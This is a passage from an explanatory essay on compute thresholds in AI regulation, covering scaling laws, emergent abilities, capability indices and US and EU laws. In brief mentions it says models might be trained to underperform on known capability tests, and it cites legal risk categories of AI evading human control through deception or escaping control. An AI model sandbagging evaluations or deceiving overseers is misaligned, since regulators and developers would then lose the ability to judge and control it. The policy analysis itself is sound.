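Here L is the final loss, and the published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which isn't zero because the next word can't always be known. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on limited text. For Gopher, these two terms are about 0.05 and 0.25. Adding parameters could have lowered Gopher's loss by at most 0.05, so DeepMind had much more to gain from training on more text.

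To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, which has a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as much data. The table lists compute, calculated with the shortcut formula, and scores on MMLU and LAMBADA. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, and LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | MMLU | LAMBADA |
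|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 43.9% | 76.2% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP | 60.0% | 74.5% |
| MT-NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | not reported | 76.6% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 67.6% | 77.4% |

Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, it averaged 65.1 percent against Gopher's 54.4. Some of the gain came from an improved training algorithm and slightly more compute, rather than from the better split of compute between parameters and data. The study also had only these two comparable runs at large scale. But the new algorithm and the extra compute were minor changes, and they seem unlikely to have made up for Chinchilla having a quarter as many parameters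 as Gopher.

Compute is also an imperfect proxy, because it predicts loss well only if the developer uses it efficiently. MT-NLG had more than seven times as many parameters as Chinchilla and used about 45 percent more compute, yet it scored lower on LAMBADA and on three of the four common-sense tests for which both have results.

### Correcting the formula

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* that the published constants were wrong. They didn't have DeepMind's raw data, so they recovered about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of the paper's graphs. The published formula fitted those runs badly, and its error margins were so narrow that DeepMind would have needed some 600,000 runs to justify them. The problems came partly from rounding and partly from a mistake in the fitting program, which averaged the errors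 instead of summing them and so stopped too early. One of the original study's lead authors confirmed this mistake.

The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They change the predictions for the two DeepMind models as follows:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Published fit: parameter penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Published fit: data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 |
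| Published fit: predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Corrected fit: parameter penalty | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Corrected fit: data penalty | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Corrected fit: predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |

At a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where the parameter penalty times α equals the data penalty times β. With the published constants, those products for Chinchilla are 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that Chinchilla had too little data. Those constants recommended around 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods pointed to about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used. With the corrected constants, both products are 0.028, which removes the contradiction between the methods and strengthens the main result. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* also confirmed that result after deliberately altering the original method. The exact formula is less certain,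 and *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that is mostly better at predicting runs outside the range used to fit it.

### Parameter counts after Chinchilla

If every developer had trained on 20 tokens per parameter, parameter count would have remained a usable proxy, because anyone could have converted it into compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that the best dense model for 10^25 FLOP, which later became the European threshold, would have about 280 billion parameters, and that a trillion-parameter model would make sense only at around 10^26 FLOP.

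Developers soon had a reason to depart from that ratio. They pay for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model, and a small model costs less to run. For a popular product, it can therefore be worth training a small model far past the point that makes the best use of training compute. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 39 tokens per parameter, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier was trained on about 21,000 per parameter, or 36 trillion in total.

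This practice also distorts compute as a proxy for capability. The corrected formula predicts a loss of about 2.14 for that small model, and the same loss for a model with about 9 billion parameters trained on 190 billion tokens, which would use about 3 percent of the compute. The formula comes from runs of at most 500 billion tokens, so this figure is a rough guide at best, and better data would change it. Still, two models trained with equal compute can differ a great deal because one developer wanted the strongest possible model and the other wanted one that was cheap to run.

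Parameter count also failed to track training compute in mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which have very large parameter counts but used comparatively little compute. Google's Switch Transformer had already reached 1.7 trillion parameters in 2021. A legal threshold based on parameters would therefore flag many of these models and miss small ones trained for a very long time. Compute handles both cases better, though not perfectly, and by 2022 it was clearly the better measure of size.

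### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in what models can do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of apparent examples. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the trend from smaller models. Performance stays near chance over a wide range of compute and then climbs steeply.

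GPT-3 models could hardly do three-digit addition and subtraction until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, models from three families did no better than guessing at around 10^22 FLOP and far better at 3 to 5 × 10^23. Even the largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a broadly similar design, later passed the test at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

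If dangerous abilities arrive this suddenly, a developer could train a slightly larger model and find that it has one they didn't expect. Sudden jumps might also make compute thresholds easier to set, because legislators could place the line just below the jump, but only if it came at about the same compute in every model family. The compute required varied between families. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10^23 FLOP to do the arithmetic that GPT-3 could do with a quarter as much. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored above chance, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did not, despite using slightly more compute. Wei and colleagues suggested that better data and design changes were likely reasons, and concluded that no single proxy captures every aspect of scale.

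In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers had scored the answers. Suppose a problem has a five-digit answer and the model gets no credit unless all five digits are right. If each digit has the same independent chance of being correct, the chance of full marks is that number to the fifth power. With invented values:

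| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 95% | 0.25 | 77% |

The model improves steadily from the first row to the last, but the final column alone shows values near zero and then a steep rise. A small test hides more of the improvement, because a model that answers one question in a thousand correctly will usually score zero on 100 questions and seem to lack the ability.

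Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on how performance is measured, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a steady improvement. When they added more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. Of the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-bench, more than 92 percent appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice rule that gives credit only if the model rates the correct option highest. LaMDA's jumps under the multiple-choice rule disappeared when they rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far the probabilities a model assigns are from the correct answer.

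Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated the "mirage" argument. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answers improved while accuracy stayed near chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because they couldn't tell from the loss at what scale accuracy would start to rise. Wei later wrote in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the argument was worth discussing but not convincing.

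Some studies also report abrupt change under smooth measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models on MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark during training. Performance began to improve once the loss fell below a certain level, whether measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures of a small model's output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends giving more credence to a claim of emergence if it holds across different scoring rules, prompts and subsets of questions.

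Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the published examples. This helps with forecasting, since a developer who gives partial credit can see an ability developing in smaller models. But even when the underlying improvement is gradual, the danger grows quickly over a fairly narrow range of reliability. Someone following a ten-step procedure fails if one step is wrong, so a real attack works much like exact-match scoring. If a model's reliability at each step rises from 80 to 95 percent, its chance of completing all ten rises from 11 to 60 percent.

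### How well compute predicts general ability

Single benchmarks are a poor way to study compute over several years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found a way to join many of them into one scale. The research group Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

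score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the slope sets how quickly scores on a benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent on it. A program finds the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. In the 2025 fit, GPT-4 had a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65. On a benchmark with a slope of 1 where GPT-4 scored 50 percent, GPT-5 should score about 74 percent. The public index uses a different scale, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Epoch AI changed the statistical model to get better-justified uncertainty estimates.

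The index is fitted without any compute data, so a correlation between the two is informative. Epoch AI reports that general capability is strongly correlated with both training compute and release date. Because newer models also tended to use more compute, some of the apparent effect of compute must come from better methods, and the raw correlation can't separate the two. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) shows accuracy on two benchmarks rising with compute, but newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount.

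Compute tracks capability best within a single model family, where the developer changes the size and keeps nearly everything else the same. It is less reliable between families, or even between one company's successive models. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out in early 2025, but Ho and colleagues put its capability at 2.09, below o1-mini (2.16) and o3-mini (2.29), two small models that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when leading companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

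The evidence is thinnest for the models that the laws are mainly meant to cover. Denain's trends leave out many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no compute estimates. A discussion under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* raises the same problem for closed models, especially recent ones. A strong correlation among older and more open models therefore gives little support for a threshold at the frontier.

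A general score also hides differences between abilities. Epoch AI found that the index's correlation with individual benchmarks ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These figures are somewhat inflated because each benchmark helps determine the index. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the benchmarks cover coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. A model's score on them is only indirect evidence of whether it could help someone build a weapon.

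## How compute thresholds became law, 2023 to 2026

Governments began writing training compute into their rules soon after researchers settled on it as the better measure of size. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023, contained the first working compute threshold, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI. The European Union adopted its AI Act the following June. California, New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. Heim and Koessler mention an early draft of a Chinese law that listed training compute among its criteria.

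All of these American and European rules set their main threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. They differ more in what they require of developers who cross it, and in whether a regulator can act against a dangerous model below it.

### The American executive order

The order, published in the Federal Register (2023), targeted "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

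This definition describes dangerous capability fairly directly, but a developer can't apply it to a model that doesn't exist yet. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until the Secretary set them, the threshold was 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as the genetic code of viruses.

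Companies above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model's parameters, and how they protected those parameters from theft. They also had to share the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Until the government issued testing standards, this meant the results of any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence operations and self-replication. The order did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

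Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. The threshold was a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, within one data centre and with fast connections between the machines. A cluster of that size running at its peak would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days and 10^23, the much stricter biological threshold, in about 17 minutes. Real training runs are slower.

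The parameter floor and the temporary reporting line could give different results. Training a biological model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, enough to cross the reporting line, but the model would have too few parameters to meet the order's definition of a dual-use model. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finalised it when President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Federal policy has since relied more on cooperation. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

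### The European presumption

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, and the Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model crosses this threshold or the provider learns that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model and the hardware it runs on. These obligations began to apply in August 2025.

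A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the Commission decides. Regulators can therefore correct a false positive, but only after the provider has notified them and made its case.

The Commission can also correct a miss. It can designate a model below 10^25 if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the line, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

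- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other capability evaluations
- the model's reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

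European law thus still lists parameter count as one consideration among several, but sets no threshold for it. Reach is a different kind of criterion, because a widely used model can do more damage when it fails, even if it is no more capable than its rivals.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower threshold of 10^23 operations as a rough test of whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video counts as general-purpose. Providers of models above that threshold have basic duties such as documentation, and the systemic-risk duties still begin at 10^25. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original.

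### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024. The final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations if that compute cost more than $100 million. If another developer fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, the result would have counted as a new covered model.

The cost test would have made the bill's reach depend on the price of computing. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, the two tests would coincide. If prices then halved, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million, and a developer could use 2 × 10^26 before the bill applied. Falling prices would therefore have raised the compute threshold automatically, regardless of what models near it could do.

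SB 1047 would have imposed heavy duties on developers whose models crossed its threshold. The law firm ZwillGen lists safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours, the ability to shut a model down completely, and penalties calculated as a percentage of computing cost. The bill would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

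A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped most of those duties. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a foundation model above that threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

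Every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, and must not retaliate against safety staff who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and report regularly to the state on risks from models they use internally.

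The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Each large developer must set its own capability thresholds for judging whether a model could pose such a risk. The law uses compute to determine which companies must do this, and those companies are supposed to use their own tests to determine which models need safeguards.

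The revenue test spares small companies the heavier duties, but revenue is a poor measure of a model's danger. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but no revenue could train the largest model in the world and owe only the basic duties. Even those would be weakly enforced, because the law's civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers.

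### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that a frontier model in that version had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. That version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, so it would have applied to some small models.

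Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that it would impose broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They removed the distillation clause and brought the law close to California's, with the same 10^26 compute threshold and $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

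Some differences remain in the New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. Universities in the state are exempt when they do academic research.

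Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026, after the bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and the first to require outside audits. The law's definitions match California's. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules.

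Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit concerns the developer's conduct, so an auditor could find that a developer had followed its framework without establishing whether the framework's capability thresholds were sensible or what the model could do.

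| Rule | Main compute line | Additional test | Who can change the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | None for the temporary lines | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | None, but the provider can contest | European Commission | Duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 | Compute cost above $100 million | A state agency | Vetoed September 2024 |
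| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the fuller duties | Legislature, after yearly advice | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly advice | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Legislature, after yearly advice | In force from January 2027, with main duties from 2028 |

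Llama 3.1 405B falls above the European line and below the American ones, and DeepSeek-V3 falls below them all.

### Where the numbers came from

Legislators chose both figures by looking at existing models. The European threshold covered GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra, while the American threshold was meant for the next generation of models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* puts 10^26 at roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4.

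Nobody derived either number from evidence about where dangerous capability begins, and in 2023 there was little such evidence. Heim and Koessler acknowledge high uncertainty about how much risk comes with any given amount of compute. Legislators then copied the American figure from one bill to the next. When Illinois adopted it in 2026, the executive order that introduced it had been revoked a year and a half earlier. The figure had also come within the industry's reach, although it was originally chosen to be just beyond it.

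This was predictable, because the compute used for the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote. At that rate it grows fivefold in about 14 months and tenfold in about 20, so any fixed threshold set near the frontier is soon well below it.

Whether a legislature should then raise or lower the threshold depends on its purpose. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. Heim and Koessler also give three reasons to raise it: experience may show that models just above the threshold pose little risk, the law will reach companies with fewer resources to comply as computing gets cheaper, and society may become better at withstanding attacks. A regulator needs evidence about actual models to know which way to move the threshold.

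The European Commission can amend its threshold through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the member states can block. The Act requires it to take algorithmic improvements into account. California's process is weaker because only the legislature can change the definitions, although the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to update them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a foundation model, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), but legislators removed that power.

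California also requires the department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the most advanced models, which suggests raising the threshold as models grow. The department must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Compute does well on all three criteria, while a capability test would be hard to apply before training. The review could therefore easily keep compute even if it became a weaker proxy for danger.

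The responsible agencies in New York and Illinois may propose changes to the law in their yearly reports. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. New York's office can write rules to implement the state's law and consider additional reporting requirements, but the 10^26 figure is in the statute.

Fixed review dates are still worth having. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites a survey of American federal agencies, which were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for doing so. It also recommends letting a regulator change a threshold first and take public comments afterwards, because ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. None of the three states has given an agency that power over its compute threshold.

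### How many models the lines catch

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations. Only a handful had exceeded that threshold when European legislators agreed on it. The number of models above 10^23 operations had already grown in a similar way, from two in 2017 to more than 200 by the time the Institute for Law and AI published its article.

Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with 90 percent confidence in each range. They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. If they are right, the American threshold will soon cover more models than the European one did in 2025.

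They compared this with a moving threshold, which would cover any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, within the ten to twenty that Erben and colleagues considered right for the European rules. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but it would end scrutiny of older models simply because someone had trained a bigger one.

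These counts can exaggerate the burden, because one company may train several of the models and the state laws impose their fuller duties only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A growing count also doesn't prove that the threshold has become too low, because a regulator would want to know about all 300 models if each could help someone build a weapon.

### The case for a compute filter

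Defenders of compute thresholds rely on several practical advantages, most importantly that compute can be measured early. A developer that knows before training that its model will cross the threshold has time to strengthen its security, and a regulator has time to ask questions before release.

Outsiders can also check a developer's declared compute without access to the model or its training data. Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so a regulator could compare the declared figure with the developer's bills, much as DeepSeek's chip-hours confirm the estimate for DeepSeek-V3. But some developers don't rent their chips, and there is still no industry standard for measuring and reporting training compute.

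Training a model with more compute also costs more money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of GPT-4 at well over $100 million, and researchers estimated that Gemini Ultra cost between $70 million and $290 million. A compute threshold at that level excludes almost every university and small company, so regulators don't have to decide who deserves an exemption. This advantage shrinks as computing gets cheaper, which is why legislators in California and New York added first cost tests and then revenue tests.

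Heim and Koessler also argue that the measure is hard to cheat, because a developer who cuts training compute will generally end up with a less capable and so less dangerous model. They treat better algorithms as gradual progress in the field rather than evasion. Their argument holds if the developer only trains less, but it is less convincing if the developer moves work into stages that the law doesn't count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* accepts that companies may find creative ways to account for their compute, or move to data centres in countries with looser rules.

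The main alternative is to choose which models to regulate by testing their capabilities. According to the institute's article, capabilities correspond more closely to risk than compute does, but using them as the trigger has several problems. Results vary with the wording of questions, and evaluators have no standard set of tests. A test can reveal an ability but can't easily prove that a model lacks one. Developers might also train a model to underperform on a known test. Thorough testing is expensive too, so requiring it for every model would most burden the small developers that a compute threshold exempts.

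The institute's article therefore concludes, like Heim and Koessler, that compute should be the initial filter, followed by capability tests. Heim and Koessler want the threshold to help regulators see possible risks and to make companies spend money on understanding them. They would allow some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers could drop any that later proved unnecessary.

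### The objections, and what a filter can answer

In July 2024, Sara Hooker, then head of the research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly, and that governments had picked their thresholds without good evidence. She pointed out that scaling laws predict a model's loss much better than they predict which abilities it will have. She also cited small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the previous year's Falcon 180B.

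Falcon 180B used about 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama 3 8B about 7 × 10^23, according to the shortcut formula and figures that both developers published. Llama 3 8B, the better model, therefore used roughly a fifth of the compute. This is good evidence that compute ranks models poorly when developers improve their data and methods between models. It is weaker evidence against the laws, because both models fall well below 10^25 operations and neither was at the frontier of capability. Showing that a threshold had failed would require a model below it with an ability that the law was written to cover.

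Hooker still saw a use for compute, but she preferred thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures in an index of risk. Heim and Koessler replied that she had raised relevant problems but had misjudged what thresholds are for and misdescribed some of the rules that use them. Their views on obsolescence are closer than they seem, since Heim and Koessler also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other metrics. They disagree largely about whether governments will do so in time, and the American state laws give some support to Hooker's pessimism.

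In his September 2024 veto message, Newsom criticized SB 1047 for both kinds of error. He said it would apply strict standards even to basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone had deployed it somewhere dangerous. He also warned that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", so a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

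Researchers had already produced an example of what he feared. They took MegaSyn, a program for designing medicines, and set it to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it generated tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Designing a molecule on a computer is far from making a weapon, but a threshold of 10^26 operations would never have covered such a program.

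Defenders answer that a threshold only selects models for closer scrutiny and doesn't establish that they are dangerous. This is a good answer to the complaint about false alarms, and the laws mostly follow it. The executive order required reports, companies can challenge Europe's presumption, and a small company that crosses California's threshold must do little more than publish a short document and report serious incidents. Newsom also rejected a bill that attached heavy duties to 10^26 operations, but signed one that attached lighter duties to the same number.

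The answer is much weaker for dangerous models that fall below the threshold, and the laws differ sharply in how they treat them. The European Commission can designate a general-purpose model of any size, though it has to learn about the model first. The three states have no such power. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold but don't require it.

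Specialised models are a further gap, and lowering the thresholds wouldn't close it. The state laws cover only foundation models, which must be designed for general use, and Europe's systemic-risk rules cover only general-purpose models. A model built solely to design proteins could be trained with 10^27 operations and still fall outside all of them. Only the executive order set a threshold for biological models, at 10^23 operations, and no one replaced it after the order was revoked. California's legislators recognised part of the problem in SB 53's findings, where they warned that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

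## How better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Training methods and data keep improving, so developers will eventually be able to reach a capability that once took 10^26 operations while staying under a threshold set at that number. How soon depends on how fast methods and data improve. Researchers have been trying to measure that rate since 2020, and their estimates differ widely.

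### Measuring efficiency on a fixed task

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The cleanest way to measure it is to fix the level of performance and compare how much compute different methods need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. They fixed performance at the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 program that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the test photographs. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs, mostly from public code, and recorded how much compute each had used when it matched that accuracy.

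EfficientNet, a 2019 design, needed 44 times less compute to train than AlexNet, a 2012 design, to classify images with the same accuracy. AlexNet took 22 times as many passes through the training photographs, and each pass took twice as many operations. Over those seven years, the compute needed halved about every 16 months.

The figure is fairly sensitive to how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet was almost as accurate after 62 passes as after the full 90, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Progress was also faster on other tasks, such as one translation benchmark, where the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress overall, because it measures gains only after a capability exists and leaves out the advances that made it possible. That omission matters less for a legal compute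 threshold, which becomes less effective at catching models with a given ability only after some model has that ability.

### Estimates for language models

Retraining a decade of language models would be very expensive, so Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, worked from results for 231 models dating from 2012 to 2023. They started from the Chinchilla formula, which predicts loss from parameters (N) and training tokens (D), and replaced both with "effective" quantities that grow over time:

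effective N = N × e^(a × years)

effective D = D × e^(b × years)

The constants a and b describe how quickly better methods make each parameter and each training token more effective. A program finds the values that best explain why newer models predict text better than older ones of the same size. Compute is proportional to the number of parameters (N) times the number of tokens (D), so the growth rates of effective parameters and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. If effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16 months, the compute needed for a given loss would halve every eight months.

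The study's central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval is wide partly because developers adopted better methods and larger compute budgets at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study counts better data as algorithmic progress and leaves out post-training.

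The study also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, its joint first author, calls this "clearly false" in his review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He cites an objection from the researcher Parker Whitfill that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped that assumption and estimated a separate efficiency for each major developer. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. The most efficient developer got about 61 times as much from its compute as small developers did. Even within a single company, after adjusting for release date, models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as efficient as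 those near the bottom. Progress shared by the whole field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first and last parts of the period, or by half roughly every seven months.

Ho and colleagues tried another approach in 2025, using the capability scores behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models within one Llama generation share the same methods and data, so comparing them shows how much extra compute alone improves capability. Any further improvement in newer models must come from efficiency. On average, the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, halving about every four and a half months. But the estimate was fourfold with Llama 2 as the baseline and twentyfold with Llama 3.1, and the full range ran from no improvement to fiftyfold.

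Several of these figures cluster around a halving every six to eight months, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that this agreement shouldn't be reassuring. It contends that three such estimates, including a guess of fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, measure different things. One of them concerns the cost of running models, not of training them.

### Whether small developers get the same gains

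Extrapolating the 2024 study's rate from 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues warned that their data showed no gain of even 10,000-fold, and that some innovations might help only large models.

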